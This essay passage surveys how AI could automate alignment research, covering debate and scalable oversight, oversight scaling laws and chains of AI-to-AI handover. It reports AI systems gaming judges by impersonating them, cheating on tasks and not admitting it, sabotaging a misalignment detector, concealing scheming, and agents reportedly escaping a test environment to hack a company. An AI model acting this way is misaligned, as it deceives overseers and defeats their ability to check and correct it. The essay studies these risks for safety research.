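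Agents will eventually design measures as well as work towards them. Bowkis and colleagues expect those measures to have flaws that are harder to spot than those in human-designed measures, and every later project that uses a flawed measure will inherit its flaw.

It is uncertain how much worse AI research will be in practice. Wen and colleagues, for example, found most of their agents' ideas easy to understand. Reviewers can also check AI in some ways that they can't check human colleagues. They can rerun an agent from the same starting point to see whether it reaches the same conclusion, and search the record of everything it did, as Anthropic's researchers did in August to look for cheating. That helps more when the agent knowingly cheats than when it is sincerely wrong.

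### Ten tests with one blind spot

Correct papers can together lead to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, they may all be misleading.

Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be safe or scheming, and then gives it ten tests. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each test with probability 1/3.

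If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten with probability

(1/3)¹⁰ = 1/59,049.

After ten passes, the probability that the model is scheming is therefore

(1/59,049) / (1 + 1/59,049) ≈ 0.002%.

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten tests share a blind spot that lets any scheming model through. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/59,049) ≈ 0.05,

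and the probability that the model is scheming after ten passes is

0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8%.

That is about 2,800 times the first answer, even though the test results are the same and the tests are 95% likely to be independent. Passing three tests that were certain to be independent would have been more reassuring than passing these ten, because it would have left a 3.6% chance of scheming.

More tests of the same kind hardly help. A thousand passes would still leave the probability at 4.8%, because nearly all of it comes from the blind spot. One more test without the blind spot would lower it to 1.6%. The company should therefore look for different kinds of evidence, which requires some idea of what its current tests have in common.

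That may be hard to find out. Reviewers can see when two papers use the same technique, but may miss an assumption that everyone in the field makes. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't will fail at once. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies sometimes map such dependencies in a diagram of probabilities called a Bayesian network, and Bowkis and colleagues think this might help. A company could also ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

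AI models that judge answers make many of the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested juries of three small language models that voted on whether answers were correct. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. If three judges of that accuracy had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. These juries included different models, so copies of a single model would probably share even more of their mistakes.

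### Training on easier tasks

Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to get agents to do hard-to-supervise tasks well. One is to train them on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, the tendency of a skill learned in one setting to carry over to others.

For example, a company might want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. People may not be able to tell a good experiment from a bad one, but they can train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, because they can run those tests and check the predictions. An agent that became good at prediction might have learned what makes models honest, or only what makes them pass those tests. If it learned only the latter, its own experiments could repeat the tests' flaws.

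Bowkis and colleagues think models' skill at writing is weak evidence for the view, held by some people, that enough training on checkable tasks will produce good judgement in general. They argue that readers can recognise good writing even without an answer key, so readers' ratings were a reliable guide for training. Nobody has reliable ratings for the hardest alignment questions.

If people could measure how well the agents do on the hard task, they would not need the easier one. Researchers can instead use substitutes, such as tasks that experts find easy to judge and other people do not, or problems that somebody solved after the model's training data ended. They could then try several kinds of training and see which carries over best. In Anthropic's August experiments, training towards a single benchmark did not improve a model's behaviour on others, which gives some reason for caution.

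### Letting AI systems argue

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. One method, decomposition, breaks a hard question into easier ones. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than the truth against a capable opponent looking for flaws.

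In the ideal case, the judge has to check very little. Suppose one AI presents an argument with a million steps and the other says it contains a mistake. The critic says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds they are disagreeing about a single step, which the judge can examine.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved a more general result. If a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer to a question, there is a debate in which the judge needs to read at most

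log₂ *s* + 3

bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates, and about 43 for a million million. But the theorem concerns ideal debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes about the bits they read.

Real debaters may be unable to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes arguments in which one step is wrong but neither side can work out which. For example, someone might claim that a huge number is prime because it has no factor in the first range of numbers, none in the second, and so on. If the number is not prime, an opponent can quickly show this with the Miller–Rabin test, which does not reveal any factors. But to show which range contains a factor, the opponent would have to find one, and there is no known quick way to do this.

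The proposed fix is to let the opponent give probabilities instead of naming the wrong step. If one of 100 steps is wrong and the opponent cannot tell which, it can give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them are right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, so the judge learns not to rely on the argument.

Safety assessments create two further problems for such methods, according to Bowkis and colleagues. First, some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next agent. Decomposition helps if people find these questions easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they do. Second, the answers are uncertain and related to each other, and existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine them. A judge who correctly assessed each of the ten tests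 above could still arrive at 0.002% instead of 4.8%.

### What debate does for a weaker judge

In experiments, debate helps some judges and not others. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two claims about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft, and then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer.

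Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by person, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Panels of AI judges showed no significant gain, as one would expect if the judges share most of their mistakes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a second copy of that model criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate helped in three of the five pairings tested. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge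 tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

A bigger difference in ability can therefore make oversight easier. The reason may be that a better critic has more to offer, but with only five pairings, this is still a hypothesis. When debate helped, it mostly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions, which is the more dangerous mistake in a safety assessment. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit, so one good critique may be enough.

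A more capable critic can also be better at misleading the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) asked 369 people to decide who was guilty in a detective story after reading an AI debate. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study included only tricks that had influenced at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But an AI rewarded for winning debates would also keep using the tricks that worked.

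### Training against a judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of this sort of pressure by training a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and rewarding it when a weaker Gemini model accepted its answers. They knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. About a third of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's comments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the rewards it gave kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

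In the debate version, they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions and rewarded the critic when the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy no longer fell after reaching its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak, because on a task without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

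When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it faster. Letting the model reply to the critic made up for much of this. But with the weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was criticising, and the judge was easily swayed. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

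This is encouraging evidence for mathematics, where a critic's objection is either valid or not. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones when a question involves values or ambiguous evidence. Much of conceptual alignment research involves such questions.

Weak judges may do better with a format less adversarial than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. However, the judge depends on at least one adviser being honest. If both advisers have the same misconception, they may agree on a wrong answer without the judge hearing an objection.

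### How oversight fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure directly how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

so someone 400 points behind should win one game in 11.

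"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models in four games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. It measured how skill at each game depends on a model's general ability, then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 Elo points stronger.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
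| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much higher than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The estimates already assume that the overseer can use models of intermediate ability to help close the gap. Success generally becomes less likely as the gap grows, and in debate it approaches 50%.

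The games still give some reason for hope. In debate, judges with more general ability did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In the backdoor game, more capable attackers won more often mainly because their programs worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect. The exact percentages deserve less weight because they come from lines fitted to simple games. The players were also older models playing an assigned role, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently.

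Companies may not yet rely on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. It also reports no known research on how people could oversee the volume of code and experiments that automated researchers would produce.

### Judging how the work was made

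A principal who can't judge the work may still be able to judge where it came from. Carlsmith gives the example of someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook written by some professors is accurate. That person could examine the book's claims, which he calls output-focused evaluation, or consider who wrote it and how, which he calls process-focused evaluation. People usually do both, but the less they understand of the book, the more they have to rely on what they know about its authors.

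Mathematicians could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Lean and accept it without knowing how it was produced. The referring doctors described earlier did nearly the opposite and judged surgeons largely by reputation. When the researcher is an AI, evidence about the process behind its work includes how its developers trained it, how it behaves on tasks that people can check, and what interpretability tools show about how it works internally.

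The process also matters to the argument about marketplaces of ideas. Carlsmith notes that anyone who thinks people could solve alignment unaided must assume that people could recognise a solution. But when researchers read a colleague's paper, they usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right. They may not have the same assurance about an AI, so they might be able to recognise a good human solution and still be fooled by a bad AI one.

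One way to get that assurance would be to train an AI to imitate a particular researcher, whom Carlsmith calls Bob. If the AI's work closely matched Bob's wherever people could compare the two, they might trust it as much as they trust Bob on other questions. Whether this would work is an open question, and Bob may not have written enough to train on. The principal would also have to choose which researcher the AI should imitate, and researchers disagree about whose alignment work is good.

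Carlsmith doubts that decomposition and debate can take people arbitrarily far beyond their own understanding. A large team of average online workers probably could not assess new research in string theory, even if the job were divided into small tasks and AI systems debated the difficult points. Human experts might be in a similar position with superhuman alignment research. But he thinks the first automated researchers only need to match the best human experts, whose work people have a better chance of judging.

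Scheming would undermine much of the evidence about the process. A scheming AI could behave well on every task it expected people to check, and a sufficiently capable one might even disguise its internal workings. People would then have to rely more on checking the work itself, so Carlsmith is more optimistic about getting useful experiments from an AI that might be scheming than about getting trustworthy conceptual research from it.

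## Using each generation of AI to align the next

In a plan researchers call bootstrapping, people would build an AI about as good as the best human alignment researchers, become confident that they can trust it, and have it align a slightly more capable successor. That successor would align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. This way, people may not have to check a superintelligence's work themselves.

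### Four versions of the plan

In March 2022, Leike proposed the idea in his newsletter *Musings on the Alignment Problem* as a "minimal viable product" for alignment, the software industry's term for the simplest usable version of a product. He thought people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment themselves, but might be able to build an AI that could help find one. It would not need to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try far more ideas.

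Leike asked how good the best of a million such ideas would be, compared with the best of a hundred. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical idea, and the best of a million is 4.9 better. But the extra ideas are useful only if someone can tell which one is best.

OpenAI's Superalignment team, led by Leike and Sutskever, adopted this plan in July 2023. The team intended to use AI to help people judge the automated researcher's work, and to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of it inside the model. It would then deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year into a four-year programme, so the plan never had a full trial there.

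In February 2025, safety researcher Joshua Clymer described how developers might safely "pass the buck" to AI, meaning that AI agents do most of a company's software research and human oversight no longer makes much difference to safety. A company could reach this point without deciding to. If its agents completed 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, spending one minute on each would take people 167 hours a day, so they would soon be approving work without really checking it.

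Clymer does not ask whether handing over is perfectly safe, only whether it is safer than continuing with human overseers, who also make mistakes and leak secrets. He sets two conditions:

- The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires. Developers could test this by leaving the safety research of 2024 out of an AI's training data and asking it to rediscover the results.
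- The agents must be at least as trustworthy as those people, so that they go on behaving as well as they did in tests. Clymer expects this to be harder to verify.

Clymer also suggests having the agents watch one another as a second line of defence. Misaligned agents might find it hard to coordinate, at least for a while. Nicolae Ceaușescu stayed in power in Romania for years, although most people hated him, because it was hard for them to coordinate against him. Clymer admits that the comparison may fail, since similar AI agents might easily predict which of the others would report them.

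Carlsmith, writing two months later, thinks people could keep supervising the automated researcher and step in when they noticed a problem, so a complete handover isn't required. He thinks the plan can fail because people can't evaluate the research, because the AI is scheming, or because the company doesn't put in enough time, computing power and effort. Effort matters because alignment is a young field, with few examples of excellent work to train an AI on and few experts to give it feedback. The company also needs time, because even a good automated researcher would be little help if the company built a much more powerful AI a few weeks later.

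*Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. A company under pressure might let agents run its research without having good reason to trust them. Another might trust an AI's advice completely and still have people make the final decision.

### The circularity objection

The plan requires an AI that people can trust with alignment research, but people want that research because they do not know how to make AI trustworthy. *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us?* suggests that AI can do alignment research for people only if they could already do it without AI.

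Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment either, and would admit this if it were honest. In their view, an AI that could solve it would have to surpass humanity's geniuses, and nobody should build or trust such an AI before solving alignment.

Clymer's *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but not that it is more than 98% likely. He thinks agents that people can trust with year-long research projects would be enough. Thousands of them working together could achieve more than any genius. They would only have to align an AI slightly more capable than themselves, and each generation would have more labour to check the next.

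Carlsmith adds that a trustworthy human-level researcher cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could eventually align superintelligence unaided should expect them to be able to build the researcher too. He also doubts that people need to do much conceptual alignment research before building an AI that does it, just as they would not need to do much physics to build an AI physicist. Automated researchers could start with experiments, which people can evaluate fairly well, and use them to find better ways of evaluating conceptual work.

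This answers the charge of circularity, because aligning a human-level AI and aligning a superintelligence are different problems, and solving the first could help with the second. But it does not show that people can solve the first, easier problem, or that thousands of good researchers could do what Yudkowsky and Soares think requires a better researcher. For example, a thousand copies of the best physicist in ancient Greece might still not have found Newton's laws.

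The easier problem may also be harder than it looks. A reader of Clymer's reply argued that an agent able to do a year of valuable research would need general problem-solving skills, and that such an agent could then ask itself why it was doing the work and might reconsider its goals.

Clymer thinks such agents might or might not scheme. Another reader compared this to being unsure about the last digit of 139!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139. That digit has to be 0, because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who has not thought about it might consider every digit equally likely. Clymer replied that no argument about scheming is nearly so simple. He seems to be right, which is a reason to avoid confidence in either direction.

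### Ten handovers in a row

Even if the first AI is aligned, its successors may not be. Suppose there are ten handovers and each preserves alignment with probability 0.95. If failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

A risk that seems small for one handover therefore becomes a 40% risk for the chain.

| Chance that each handover succeeds | 5 handovers | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
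|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

For a ten-step chain to succeed 95% of the time, each handover would need to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If the first AI has only an 80% chance of being aligned, the 60% in the example falls to 48%.

Nobody knows the real probabilities, and failures are unlikely to be independent. The exact formula is

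P(all succeed) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₁₀,

where each *p* is the chance that a handover succeeds if all the earlier ones did. The example assumes that this chance is always 0.95, but it could rise or fall along the chain.

The whole chain would be more likely to succeed if the handovers succeeded or failed together than if they were independent. Suppose every generation uses the same method, which has a 95% chance of being sound, and the method always works if it is sound and always fails otherwise. Each handover then has a 95% chance of success, and so does the whole chain, because one success shows that the method is sound and the other handovers will succeed too.

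An AI might also repair faults it inherited. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a "Basin of Good Deference", a set of starting points from which AI systems would make their successors more aligned and wiser than themselves. An AI in the basin could start with some flaws and still lead to a good outcome. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but unsure how hard it is to get into.

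The chance would fall if later handovers were harder. A critic of Clymer's argued that different levels of ability bring different kinds of alignment problem, so experience with one may not help much with the next. Fixing hallucination in a model, for example, does little to fix sycophancy. If the first handover has a 95% chance of success and each later one is three percentage points less likely to succeed than the one before, the chance that all ten succeed is only 12%. An undetected error could also pass from each generation to the next.

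Clymer hopes to reduce the risk by taking smaller steps, but this works only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size. Ten steps that each carry a 5% risk of failure have about a 60% chance of all succeeding. Replacing them with 20 half-sized steps leaves that chance about the same if each carries a 2.5% risk, but raises it to 78% if each carries 1.25%.

Clymer compares alignment to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push but goes over the edge after a hard one. If alignment behaves like this, very small steps would carry almost no risk. He says he does not know whether it does.

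### Garbage in, garbage out

Yudkowsky asked Clymer how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones, since rewarding the arguments they like also rewards the AI for fooling them.

Yudkowsky's example was Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Suppose that in 2020 it had wanted an AI to tell it honestly whether its forecast of human-level AI in about 2050 came from groundless conformity, and that whenever it held an essay contest to find its own mistakes, its judges gave the prize to someone who said the risk was even smaller than it thought. It is hard to see how training an AI on those judges' decisions could teach it to correct them. Another reader thought Yudkowsky was unfair to the forecast, which gave human-level AI a 15% chance of arriving before 2036, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on whether the forecast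 was sound.

Clymer answered that the AI should learn how people improve their opinions rather than the opinions themselves. To illustrate, he imagined an AI that faithfully simulates Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would build and test a simulation of him working for six months, which would help build one that works for a year. Ten doublings would turn three months into 256 years. Each simulation would have to make only a small jump, and would mainly need to check that the next one was not faking.

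Yudkowsky doubted that this could get started, because he did not think anyone could train an AI to imitate him successfully without the AI becoming dangerous. A mind at that level, he argued, begins to reflect on itself. Another critic pointed out that several people working for three months cannot always replace one person working for six, since some thinking has to happen in sequence.

Clymer conceded that the simulations were probably a very inefficient method and said he had chosen them because they were easy to discuss. He expects developers instead to train early automated researchers mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then fine-tune them on harder ones with the help of other AI systems. Before handing anything over, he would want to see whether the AI changes its mind in response to evidence as sensibly as the most reasonable people do.

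This makes the judges' job easier, because people can often tell that someone is reasoning carefully about a question even when they couldn't answer it themselves. But judges who like reassuring conclusions may find the reasoning behind them more convincing, so some of the errors would still get in.

Carlsmith suggests a way to measure how well training on easier problems carries over to harder ones. If people can evaluate physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two. Success is some evidence that training on level two would carry over to level three. A scheming AI could defeat this test, as it could other tests of behaviour.

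### Bad motives and honest mistakes

A handover can fail because the AI has goals its makers do not share, or because it tries to help but makes a mistake. Another of Clymer's readers imagined a musician who is sincerely kind and well-behaved, but who ruins the economy when put in charge of it because he or she does not know how to run one. Similarly, an AI could behave well in every test and still make a disastrous decision about its successor.

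Developers worried about an AI's motives can look for signs of scheming in its reasoning or internal workings. It is less clear what to do after finding them, because training the AI not to have such thoughts might only teach it to hide them. Clymer suggests training against one detection tool and using a different one to check whether the scheming is gone. A critic replied that developers would mostly be unable to tell whether they had removed the scheming or only the signs of it, and called this the central difficulty of alignment.

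Tools for detecting deception do not catch honest mistakes, because the AI is not hiding anything. Developers would have to test its judgement on long, confusing problems, which are the hardest to grade. Redwood Research treats this judgement as a requirement separate from not scheming. The AI must be wise enough to make good decisions where feedback is poor, such as when to stop making AI more capable and work on safety.

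Redwood Research advises people to hand the work over to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Less capable systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee, and might still work more than 30 times as fast as people. But they may also make more honest mistakes, so if a much more capable AI turned out to have much better judgement, developers would have to weigh the risk of mistakes against the risk of scheming.

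Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do top-level alignment research may well not be schemers. Scheming requires long-term goals, but research can be divided into short tasks that don't require such goals. If the systems are schemers, he would look for another plan first and use them only as a temporary measure.

### How trustworthy are today's models?

Nobody has run such a chain, although Sonnet 5's retraining of a slightly stronger model resembles one step of it. There is more evidence about whether models cheat on ordinary work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of its results, including four reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

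| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The best cheating rates are low, but a research programme contains many tasks. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating on each of 100 tasks has a 55% chance of cheating at least once. At 4.1%, the chance is 98%. One shortcut in a minor experiment may do no harm, but *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports Gray Swan's warning that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings.

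Results also vary widely between tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* covers CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on it, but that rate was 11%, nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's test. The next best model, Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time. To predict how a model will behave as an alignment researcher, a developer would therefore need tests that closely resemble alignment research.

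Asking a model whether it cheated is also an unreliable way to find out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes tests of hacking ability by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), published in July 2026. Each model had 475 attempts to find a hidden piece of text without breaking the rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. When AISI asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The models may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

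This is a problem for one of Clymer's strategies, which is to ask an AI adviser whether people should hand over to it. He would not rely on the answer alone, and the adviser he has in mind would probably be more honest than these models were about their cheating. But a developer would first have to establish that the adviser was honest about itself.

More encouragingly, greater ability does not seem to make cheating unavoidable. In The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI says cheating depends substantially on how a company trains its model, including the alignment training. Gray Swan's results fit this explanation, since they differ widely even between models from the same company.

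Learning to cheat can also lead to worse behaviour. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment from 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive people about its goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it deliberately produced a weak tool for detecting misalignment.

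An automated alignment researcher that committed this kind of sabotage could not be relied on to align the next generation of AI. After ordinary training on human feedback, the model behaved well in conversation but not when programming. Telling it during training that cheating was allowed worked much better, apparently because it no longer associated cheating with being harmful. The researchers had set out to produce a cheating model, so the experiment shows that such sabotage can happen, not that it is common.

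Agents have also caused harm outside experiments. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

### Capabilities research may come first

An AI that can do alignment research can probably also make AI more capable, which Leike saw as one of the main drawbacks of his proposal. He expected companies to automate the rest of AI research anyway, so he did not think automating alignment research would affect the overall pace of AI progress.

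The larger worry is that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research. Carlsmith says much of capabilities research consists of raising a score, such as one for how well a model predicts text from the internet. Developers can train an AI directly on such scores, but alignment researchers have them for only part of their work.

Mistakes are also easier to recover from in capabilities research. A company can repeat a failed training run, but it may not get a second chance if it relies on a mistaken safety argument. AI systems may become good at hard-to-check work only after a lot of training on work that is easy to score. By then, they might be powerful enough for scheming to be a serious danger.

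Alignment research also has some advantages over capabilities research. Carlsmith says its experiments often need less computing power. Redwood Research expects extra thinking, as opposed to extra computing power, to benefit alignment more than capabilities, so alignment should progress faster relative to capabilities as AI makes thinking abundant. That would help only if companies assigned enough of this thinking to alignment.

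### Would companies pay for it?

Redwood Research describes the cost as a tax, meaning the effort needed to keep AI systems safe to rely on, as a fraction of the effort spent on making them more capable. If the tax is *t*, the share of a company's research effort left for capabilities is

1 / (1 + *t*).

A tax of 25% would take a fifth of the company's research effort, and a tax of 100% would take half. Redwood Research does not rule out a tax of 1,000%, which would leave 9% for capabilities. A company with this tax would need 11 times the resources of a rival with no tax to advance at the same speed as that rival. The tax could be negligible if researchers found a method that kept working as AI became more capable.

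A company can spend more time on alignment if it has a lead over its rivals. Redwood Research guesses that if the first handover went well and the company had a lead of about a month, the AI systems would have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks. The AI systems might also gain time by negotiating with competitors. But a company would not know in advance how much time its AI systems needed, and might use up most of its lead before the handover.

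In the best-known attempt to set aside resources for such a plan, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team's work, it never received anything close to this. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. The team still published research on weak-to-strong supervision, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

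The promise was vague, which made this easy. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The team also depended on Sutskever's influence at the company. He stopped working there in November 2023, after he and other board members tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the sources said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the beginning. The sources spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

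A single case does not show that every company would do the same, but this one exposes a weakness in Leike's original argument. He had hoped that automation would let organisations turn computing power into progress on alignment, so that a shortage of talented people would no longer hold them back. But his own team could not get the computing power. Once AI agents do most research, a company can move thousands of them from alignment to capabilities in an afternoon, without persuading anyone to change jobs.

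Companies have commercial reasons to work on alignment, because customers do not want agents that cheat. InternetUA reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in Gray Swan's test, a result both companies can advertise. But these incentives reward companies for fixing faults that customers or testers can see. The chain also depends on preventing faults that would appear only several generations later, and a company that skipped this work might look just as good until then.

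People outside the companies can do some of the work in advance. A participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* thought that getting good alignment research out of early AI systems was about as important as doing it directly, and suggested that doing a lot of alignment research now may be one of the best ways to prepare for automating it. Companies could also make firmer promises than OpenAI did by stating how much computing power alignment will get each quarter and letting an outside auditor check this.

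## Whether understanding comes back with the answer

If the delegate succeeds, the principal has to act on the answer. The principal may have only the result, may also have a good reason to believe it, or may understand why it is true. Someone who hears from a reliable mathematician that a theorem is true has a good reason to believe it, but doesn't understand why it is true unless they can follow the proof.

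The difference is clearest in mathematics, because a computer can now establish that a proof is correct before anybody understands it.

### The four colour theorem

Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. This is the four colour theorem, and part of its proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. It cannot contain a country with exactly three neighbours. If it did, we could merge that country into a neighbour, colour the smaller map with four colours and then put the country back. Its three neighbours would use at most three colours, so at least one would be free for it.

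To finish the proof, one needs a list of arrangements such that every map contains at least one of them, and then a similar argument for each. Suppose exactly three countries meet at every corner, and let *n*ₖ be the number of countries with *k* neighbours, counting the area outside the map as a country. Then

Σ (6 − *k*) *n*ₖ = 12.

Only countries with fewer than six neighbours make the sum larger, so every such map has at least one of these countries. Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that he had dealt with all these cases, but in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that Kempe's argument failed for countries with five neighbours.

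Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed a proof of the four color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer. Their program checked 1,834 arrangements of map regions, according to Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody can check the proof without a computer, and that mathematicians who had not followed the work were rather dismayed. *Proofs Versus Experiments* describes early complaints that the proof lacked structure and elegance.

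The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the proof had changed what they meant by "proof". A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a person can go through all of it. Nobody could survey this one, so people believed the theorem partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

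Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian mathematician of genius. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then starts announcing that some proofs are too long to print but that he has checked them himself. Other Martians can reconstruct only some of these proofs, but they trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko thought that people had better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but that both were relying on an authority.

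Simon is the exceptional mathematician some people would like to hire for alignment. The Martians could cite his record, but the proofs they managed to reconstruct were probably the easier ones, so a perfect record on those would be weaker evidence about the rest.

Defenders of the traditional view reply that an argument can be a proof even if people cannot survey it. On this view, Appel and Haken found an ordinary proof that is too long for people. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed most of the remaining doubt by completing a version that the proof assistant Coq could check, so people no longer had to trust a program written for this one problem. But as Cook notes, there is still no proof that shows readers why four colours are always enough.

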